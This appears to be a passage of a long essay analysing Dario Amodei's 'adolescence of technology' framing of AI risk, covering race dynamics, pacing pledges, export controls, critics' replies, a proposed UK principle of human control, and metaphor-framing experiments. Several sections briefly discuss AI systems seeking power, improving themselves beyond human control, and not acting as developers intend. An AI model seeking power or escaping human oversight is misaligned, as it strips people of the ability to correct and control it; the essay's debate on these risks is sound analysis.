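The order in this story is partly an accident. Engineers finished the first general-purpose electronic computer within months of the first atomic bomb, and building the computer didn't depend on surviving the bomb. The word "final" also doesn't fit the rest of the essay, because Amodei's last group of dangers, which includes badly planned changes to human biology, would mostly come after powerful AI and result from it.

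Amodei suggests that autocracy may become unacceptable in the age of AI, just as feudalism became unworkable with the Industrial Revolution. This resembles Marx's view that new productive forces would bring down the old order, but Amodei fears that AI could strengthen autocracy by letting a dictator rule without needing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. He argues that people should reject autocracy, not that it will disappear.

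He writes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he expects, and that some or all of the dangers may never appear. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and thinks our odds are good if we act carefully. He adds that much stronger action may eventually be justified if evidence of a concrete danger emerges.

Amodei is more sceptical about doom than about the arrival of powerful AI. He rejects the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power partly because clean-sounding theories about AI often turn out to be wrong. But his argument that nobody can stop AI is also a fairly clean theory, about the incentives of companies and states, and deserves the same suspicion.

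### Three claims in the word "inevitable"

When Amodei calls the passage inevitable, he could mean that powerful AI can be built, that someone will build it, or that nobody can change its timing.

The scaling laws are strong evidence that powerful AI can be built. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He also says that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or even from the control of fire. Inevitability is much harder to support than feasibility, because people don't build everything they could. For example, scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a human is probably possible, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it.

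Many countries have banned human cloning, but this is weak evidence that governments could prevent powerful AI. Few people badly wanted cloning, and armies don't need it, whereas AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year and could decide wars.

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because governments wanted them very much. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s. One reason they spread less than he feared is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hide. The most advanced AI systems similarly need huge numbers of chips that very few factories can produce.

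Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but thinks it might work against AI-assisted biological attacks, and cites the treaties against biological weapons as a precedent. That precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. A large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory, so an AI treaty might be easier to check. But a trained AI system is a file that people can copy, so inspectors would have to catch a violation before training finished.

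Whether someone will build powerful AI also depends on what governments expect of each other. Suppose that a government values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p. Racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4p + 4. Holding back is therefore better if p is above two-thirds. A government that puts p at 50 per cent will race, and if its rival reasons the same way, they will both end up with 4 instead of 10. Inspections that raised each government's estimate of p to 80 per cent would change their decisions.

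If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better at any value of p, and a treaty would need penalties as well as inspections. So whether someone will build powerful AI depends on how much each side wants to win and how well it can check on the other. Repeating that someone will build it can also help make it true, by lowering each side's estimate of p.

The claim that nobody can change the date is the weakest of the three. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until they had agreed on safety rules, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. The pause delayed some research by a year or two and did little lasting harm to the field. Those biologists weren't in a military race, but their example shows that researchers can delay work they are able and eager to do.

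Amodei's own case for export controls also assumes that the arrival date of powerful AI can change. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement. But he wants to slow those countries down by a few years by refusing to sell them chips and the machines that make them. Democracies could then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He calls this "a slight moderation", but it might not be slight, since he thinks powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. If it is two years away, using one year of the lead would lengthen the wait from two years to three.

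Refusing to sell chips is easier than enforcing a treaty, because it doesn't require China's consent. But if chips are scarce enough for export controls to delay China by years, counting chips could also help to enforce an agreement. The essay says there is no meaningful way to enforce one, without addressing this possibility.

### What changed during 2026

In January Amodei argued that if one company held back, the others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. But in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their AI systems. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with him within hours. A few days earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

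Their actions so far have been much more modest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes two steps that Anthropic announced at the end of November. First, it delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security. Second, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

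These waiting periods are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that reaching a critical level of capability might take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each would then add at most 84 days, whereas waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. A year or more would be a substantial delay by the standards of Amodei's January essay, but only if every leading company had to wait.

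Amodei has therefore largely dropped the claim that nobody can change when powerful AI arrives, but he still holds that someone will build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". This account is more useful than the story about thousands of worlds because it identifies choices that people can make.

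He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". But *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause if China joined it and both sides could verify it. In terms of the table, he would hold back if he could be confident that the rival would too. His January essay treated that confidence as unattainable. Whether it is attainable depends on inspectors, chips and diplomacy, which the idea of adolescence doesn't help us assess.

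### Laws, chips and taxes

Amodei's main proposals in the January essay mostly don't need the adolescence framing.

The first is that the law should require large AI companies to disclose how they test their systems and what problems they find. He supported two such laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He argues that outsiders can't judge a danger that only the developers have studied, and that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic, for example, runs filters that block help with biological weapons. For some models, these filters make up nearly 5 per cent of the cost of answering users, and a rival could save that money by leaving them out. People commonly make the same kind of argument for regulating drug trials or factory waste. In a June essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was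 also proposing a law on testing the most advanced models.

The framing could even make these proposals harder to defend. If our political systems are too immature to handle AI, we might not trust them to write good laws about it. It is more useful to ask about particular abilities, such as whether a state agency can hire people who understand a test report several hundred pages long. An agency might gain that ability within a year without society as a whole becoming more mature.

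Amodei's case for export controls depends on facts about manufacturing. He says that chips are the main bottleneck for powerful AI, that China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity, and that those years are likely to be critical. He also thinks it would be worse for the Chinese government to get powerful AI first than for democracies to. He acknowledges that democracies could turn AI against their own citizens, and compares them to an immune system that may attack the body it protects. His argument therefore needs a reason to trust some governments with powerful AI more than others, and the claim that humanity as a whole is immature doesn't provide one.

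The case for taxation depends on economic forecasts. Amodei thinks AI could raise economic growth to 10 or 20 per cent a year while leaving many people with low wages or no work. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American national output, and that Musk's, at roughly $700 billion in January 2026, was already a larger share. If a few people own most of what the economy produces, they may also come to control the government. Someone who accepts these forecasts has a reason to support taxing the people who gain most, whatever they think about the stages of civilization.

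The adolescence framing affects how long economic policies for AI should last. Amodei describes his economic proposals as ways to "buy time" until AI can help redesign markets. That makes sense if the disruption is temporary. But if AI permanently replaces most human work, people without wages will need another source of income indefinitely. A government that expected a brief adolescence might set up a ten-year fund when it needed a permanent tax.

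### Replies to the essay

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about chips and welcomes much of the rest of Amodei's essay. But he thinks the essay stops too early. Amodei considers what a country of geniuses might do at roughly its starting level of ability, whereas Mowshowitz expects the geniuses to start building even better AI immediately. Amodei does mention that AI is already speeding up AI research, but most of his scenarios leave out where that would lead. If Mowshowitz is right, "adolescence" is a misleading word for the period, because a teenager has years to learn from experience and we might have only months.

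Mowshowitz also accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried than he is. Amodei writes that their argument assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer that an AI that wanted a hundred different things would have the same reason to seek power as one that wanted only paperclips, because power helps with nearly any goal. This is a fair correction, though it doesn't show that AI systems will pursue their goals so single-mindedly.

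Another critic, Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 it argued for acting as if AI might be extremely hard to make safe unless there was enough evidence that it wasn't. In the January essay, Amodei wants stronger evidence of danger before anyone takes much more significant action. The two positions are partly compatible, since the essay accepts a lower standard of evidence for a company's own precautions than for laws that bind everyone. But Amodei also thinks a mistake could be irreversible, and it makes less sense to wait for clear evidence of a possible disaster the worse and more sudden it would be.

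The essay also gives little reason to expect that adulthood will follow. Amodei describes how good life with powerful AI could be, but that doesn't show how likely we are to get there. He takes comfort from humanity's habit of finding the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute". Mowshowitz replies that the same is true of Inspector Clouseau. The objection has merit, because people can look back only on disasters that humanity survived. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to the November essay, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei again asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

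Other readers asked whether Amodei could be impartial. Quartz wrote that his warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital". Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the suspicion that Amodei was protecting his market position, and thinks he feels obliged to say what he sees coming. Some of the essay's proposals go against Amodei's interests, such as taxing AI companies and making them disclose their problems. But his claim that someone else will build powerful AI serves his interests, because Anthropic also uses it to justify building powerful AI itself. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, though it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

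*The Adolescence is Already Here*, an essay by a university teacher, argues that some of the harms Amodei expects from future systems have already begun. Students who used to work out their ideas by writing essays now give the work to a chatbot, and many freeze when asked to think for themselves. The teacher's husband came to rely on a chatbot whenever he was uncertain, and the teacher sometimes confides in one instead of a friend. The teacher has since replaced some written assignments with recorded conversations, which are harder to hand over to a machine.

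This evidence consists of a few people's experiences, and the essay says it comes from observation rather than measurement. Amodei also mentions early signs of unhealthy relationships with AI. But the teacher's argument raises a problem for the usual picture of adolescence, in which power grows quickly and wisdom slowly. If people practise judgement less because machines do it for them, using AI could make us less wise as it makes us more powerful. In that case, waiting to grow up wouldn't help, and schools would have reason to act now, however far away powerful AI is.

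### Four policies from one premise

Amodei uses humanity's immaturity to argue for going ahead carefully. Others who share a similar belief that we are not ready reach very different conclusions.

Some writers want to halt AI development. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He doesn't believe that we are only a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He argues that a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would favour resuming development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon,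 and thinks they need to stop because slowing down would still leave them heading for the edge. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* (PoliticsHome, July 2026) makes a similar case.

Someone who thinks a long period of immaturity is dangerous could also argue for speed, against both a pause and the slower pace Amodei favors. They could cite Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), who argue that getting richer sooner can lower total risk, though that argument concerns technology in general.

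Still others want governments to supervise AI. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Two months earlier he had said that the biggest decisions about AI should not be left to technology companies (Koopman 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a new multinational treaty. Jones was responding to warnings from people in the industry, including Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

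We can't choose among these policies just by saying that humanity is immature. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe and how much we can achieve without China. Anyone who wants to speed up has to show that the danger depends mainly on how long we are exposed to it, whereas Häggström thinks it comes from moving forward blindly. A supervisor is useful only if it understands the technology and can make companies obey.

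These policies also differ on who the adults are. Under Lifland's, researchers would have to judge when it was safe to start again. For those who want speed, the adults are our richer descendants, who can't help us yet. For Burnham, they are elected governments. Kevin Frazier's *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) assesses Amodei's proposals as possible guidance for American state and federal lawmakers, which suggests that he sees legislators as the adults.

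Amodei assigns the role of guardian to several parties. He wants democracies to hold autocracies in check and laws to restrain companies like his own. He also compares the document that sets out the values of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens on reaching adulthood. Here the AI company is the parent and the AI is the child. Yet he hopes that trustworthy AI will help us anticipate and prevent later dangers, which would make the AI humanity's guardian.

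Mill's guardian had no fixed date for leaving and benefited from staying, and any of these guardians could have the same fault. An elected government is the safest of them in this respect because voters can remove it. But Burnham's government answers only to British voters, while the systems it wants to restrain affect everyone.

### A principle with no end date

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the details of what Burnham proposed on 30 November. He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, in ways we might not understand or be able to control. He wants countries to accept the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Under it:

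- people could tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in
- developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts could check how developers manage those risks
- the public could be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and several of these points resemble what Amodei wants from the law, but the reasons for them don't depend on a theory of history. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a briefing letter to Burnham from Britain's AI Security Institute. The letter says there are "no known methods" for making sure an AI model always acts as its developers intend. It also says that companies already use AI to develop new models, and that in September OpenAI's research agents did work the company valued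 at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A government can act on findings like these and reconsider if someone discovers a reliable method.

The principle differs from the adolescence argument because it has no end point. Parents supervise a teenager so that they can eventually stop, whereas Burnham's "always" would apply to a wise civilization as much as to a foolish one. This avoids having to decide when humanity is mature. It also means that later generations would break the agreement if they let an AI system make some decisions without human control, even if they had good evidence that it decided better.

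The word "humans" is also very broad. A dictator who used obedient AI to watch every citizen would be a human in control of AI, and so would a company head who used it to take over a government. Burnham's reference to elected governments and his last guardrail suggest that he would object to both. But many members of the G20, including China, would be unlikely to agree that only elected governments should control AI. Negotiators could get everyone to sign a promise of human control by not specifying which humans, but such an agreement would do nothing to prevent the seizure of power that Amodei fears.

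## How the framing affects public reasoning about AI risk

Describing humanity as an adolescent adds little to the case for any particular AI policy, but it could affect which policies people support. A reader might expect humanity to grow up, or might want a parent to step in. Psychologists have tested other metaphors for similar effects, mostly by giving people the same facts in different words and comparing their conclusions.

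### A beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The others suggested tackling causes such as poverty and poor schools.

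That gap is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, which lets researchers compare effects across different scales. Only 3 per cent of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the statistics had.

In online follow-ups, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" produced a similar gap. It also affected which information people wanted to look at next, with 40 per cent of the beast group choosing the police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. But this effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read after it. If so, an image in an essay's title and opening should have more influence than the same image at the end.

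Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that nobody had compared the two metaphors with a plain wording in the same experiment, so they added a group that read "Crime is a problem". They based their experiments on a later study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which people chose from a list of policies. They ran one in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026.

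The metaphors made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's two favourite policies involved enforcement. The average was 1.10 for the plain wording, 1.09 for the virus and 1.05 for the beast. In the two experiments that also asked people's views beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read, so the news that crime was rising seems to have changed their minds. The Dutch average, for example, rose from 1.16 to 1.44.

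This doesn't settle the matter. People who choose from a list may be harder to influence than people who have to think of their own suggestions, as the students did in 2011. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, a database entry on the 2011 study, records one successful replication, in German. A later reanalysis of Steen and colleagues' data also reported framing effects.

### The average effect of a political metaphor

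Brugman, Burgers and Vis's *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphor with a plain message on a political topic, so the 2011 crime study didn't qualify. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who read the metaphor was more persuaded than about 54 per cent of those who read the plain version. If the metaphor had no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

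The average effect was only 0.04 in studies that changed metaphorical words, such as calling a political dispute a battle. It was 0.22 in studies that built a whole message around a metaphorical idea, such as reporting an election as a contest of military strategy. Replacing "a period of high risk" with "technological adolescence" only changes words, while organizing an entire argument around growing up is closer to building a whole message around a metaphor. A long essay might therefore have a larger effect than a slogan. However, messages built around different ideas often contain different facts too. An article about who is ahead in the polls gives readers different information from an article about tax policy, so the metaphor may not account for all of the larger effect.

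Brugman and colleagues also found larger effects on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes such as support for a policy (0.10). They found no reliable effect on people's intentions, although only ten studies had measured intentions. Studies in journals reported somewhat larger effects than dissertations and conference papers, so even these averages may be a little too high.

### Fighting cancer

Research on cancer is more relevant to AI than research on crime in one respect, because it concerns a danger that people can reduce by limiting what they do. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *The war on prevention*, asked 313 people to read a short text about bowel cancer. One version described the growth of cancer cells as "hostile" and as an enemy uprising. People who read it were less willing to limit alcohol, red meat and fatty food than people who read a neutral version. Their average willingness was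 3.69 on a seven-point scale, against 4.17 for the neutral version, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. They were no more willing to eat vegetables or have a screening test.

Hauser and Schwarz's explanation is that fighting an enemy makes people think of attacking, and cutting down on bacon doesn't feel like an attack. In a smaller experiment, they asked 64 people to list ways of avoiding cancer, and those who had read the enemy wording listed fewer that involved cutting down on something. The metaphor apparently affected which ones came to mind.

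*The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2020) compared the effects of describing a patient's "battle" with cancer and his "journey" with it. Among 200 people, those who read about a battle agreed more with fatalistic statements, such as the claim that people who are meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. They averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale, against 2.24 for the journey group. This result needs some caution because 23 people in the battle group had dropped out before answering these questions, compared with 13 in the journey group. The battle wording also didn't make people more vigilant in another experiment, where about a third of each group said they would put off seeing a doctor about a worrying symptom.

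The adolescence image could have similar side effects. It might make people think of parental supervision and patience, and overlook measures that have no equivalent in family life, such as counting chips or inspecting data centres. It might also make the danger seem likely to pass by itself. The cancer studies don't establish either effect, but they are a good reason to look for both.

### Metaphors for AI

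In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of analogies for AI and argued that they can influence which policies seem natural. For instance, a regulator may look to arms control if they think of AI as a weapon, or to safety standards if they think of it as a consumer product.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected about 11,800 metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 by asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups, including tools, brains, friends, gods and thieves. By their automated measures, the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer over the period.

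The metaphors, together with their scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness, also accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. But someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so these figures don't show whether giving people a new metaphor would change their minds.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like language changes what people think of it. Most of the 815 American participants read several pages about chatbots or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plainer language. One version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading,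 participants answered questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. The wording made little or no difference to their answers.

A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially. The articles differed from the other texts in content as well as tone, and one compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, so we can't tell how much of the change came from arguments and how much from imagery. But the change shows that people's views of AI can shift in a single sitting, which makes the lack of an effect from human-like language more informative. Hou and colleagues point out that such language might still have an effect if people encountered it repeatedly over a long time.

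None of these experiments tested the adolescence framing. Calling AI an adolescent is human-like language, so Hou and colleagues' result is some reason to expect that reading it once would have little effect. Calling humanity an adolescent is a different metaphor, because it describes the people facing the technology rather than the technology.

### Who the adolescent is

Amodei's essay mostly treats humanity as the adolescent, and so does the UIC Law Library's image of the teenager with a supercar. But the title, *The Adolescence of Technology*, literally refers to technology as the adolescent, and Amodei's comparison of Claude's guiding document to a parent's letter fits that reading.

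| | Humanity is the adolescent | Technology is the adolescent |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Everyone shares it, including people with no say over AI | Developers have it, as the parents |
| Time | People need time to become wiser | The technology needs time to improve |
| Remedy | Better institutions, and perhaps slower development | Training and supervision, relaxed as AI proves itself |

Seeing humanity as immature can support the opposite conclusion about delay from seeing the technology as immature. If humanity is immature, postponing more powerful AI gives people longer to prepare. But postponing the next version of an immature technology could leave us with today's faults for longer, so someone might argue for getting through this stage quickly.

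That argument would rely on a weak part of the comparison. Teenagers usually become more sensible as they become stronger, because both are part of growing up. But an AI system can become more capable without becoming more trustworthy, and if its goals are bad, greater capability makes it more dangerous. Someone who thinks of AI as a teenager may also assume it should one day be independent, which Burnham's principle rules out.

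Describing technology, rather than humanity, as the adolescent identifies the developers more clearly, but it may also excuse them by casting them as parents. We usually blame a seventeen-year-old for crashing a car more than his parents, whereas we blame a company when a design fault in its product injures someone.

### Hope and false reassurance

The strongest argument for the image is that it conveys danger without hopelessness. Nearly everyone has been a teenager or known one, so readers can easily see that a person can be at serious risk and still have a good future. A writer who says only that AI might kill everyone could leave readers feeling that nothing they do matters. Hauser and Schwarz's results on fatalism suggest this worry is reasonable, since a small change of wording may have affected how much control people thought they had over a disease.

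Critics of the adolescence image suspect that it implies people will grow out of the problem. This possible harm has much the same source as the benefit, since teenagers seem a hopeful example largely because most of them grow up safely. Readers might come away believing that the danger is serious but that good laws and careful engineering can reduce it, which would encourage them to act, or that humanity will get through it as teenagers do, which would encourage them to wait. A survey that asked only whether people felt optimistic about AI would miss this difference.

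The other suspected harm is that the phrase "humanity's adolescence" hides who makes the decisions. A reader who thinks humanity is behaving recklessly may not ask which companies are training the most powerful systems or which officials could stop them. Amodei names companies and governments throughout his essay, so the phrase may do little harm there. It could do more in a headline or a short speech, where nothing else tells people who is responsible.

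### How to test it

Researchers could test these claims by giving three groups the same page of facts about AI, with different opening sentences:

- "Humanity is in its adolescence, and AI is giving it more power than it is ready to handle."
- "AI is in its adolescence, and it is gaining more power than people are ready to handle."
- "AI is becoming more powerful than people are ready to handle."

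The page should return to the image once or twice in the versions that use it, without adding any facts. Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish the questions they meant to ask:

- How likely is the danger from AI to shrink if governments and companies do nothing more about it?
- How much could new laws or safety research reduce the danger?
- How much responsibility do AI companies, governments, users and AI systems each have for preventing harm?
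- What should people do about the danger? (Participants would answer in their own words, and two people who didn't know which version each participant had read would sort the answers.)

The researchers would also name one main comparison in advance, such as whether readers of the first version are more likely than readers of the plain version to expect the danger to shrink by itself. Three versions and several questions allow many comparisons, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance even if the wording had no effect.

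The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. A difference of 0.2 is roughly a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of people who agree with a statement. Three groups of this size make nearly 1,200 people. Steen and colleagues excluded about 15 per cent of the people in their largest experiment, mostly for reading too fast or too slowly, so recruiting about 1,400 would be sensible.

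The experiment would support the critics if people who read that humanity is an adolescent were more likely to expect the danger to shrink without further action. It would support the defenders if those readers had more faith in laws and research but were no more likely to expect the danger to pass by itself. The wording could also have both effects. Asking participants at the end who they thought the adolescent was would show whether they had understood the wording as intended, and repeating the questions a few weeks later would show whether any effect had lasted.

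An experiment of this size could easily miss a smaller effect. If the true difference were 0.11, the average that Brugman and colleagues found, the experiment would detect it only about one time in three. Detecting a difference of 0.04, their average for changes in wording alone, would take about 9,800 people in each group.
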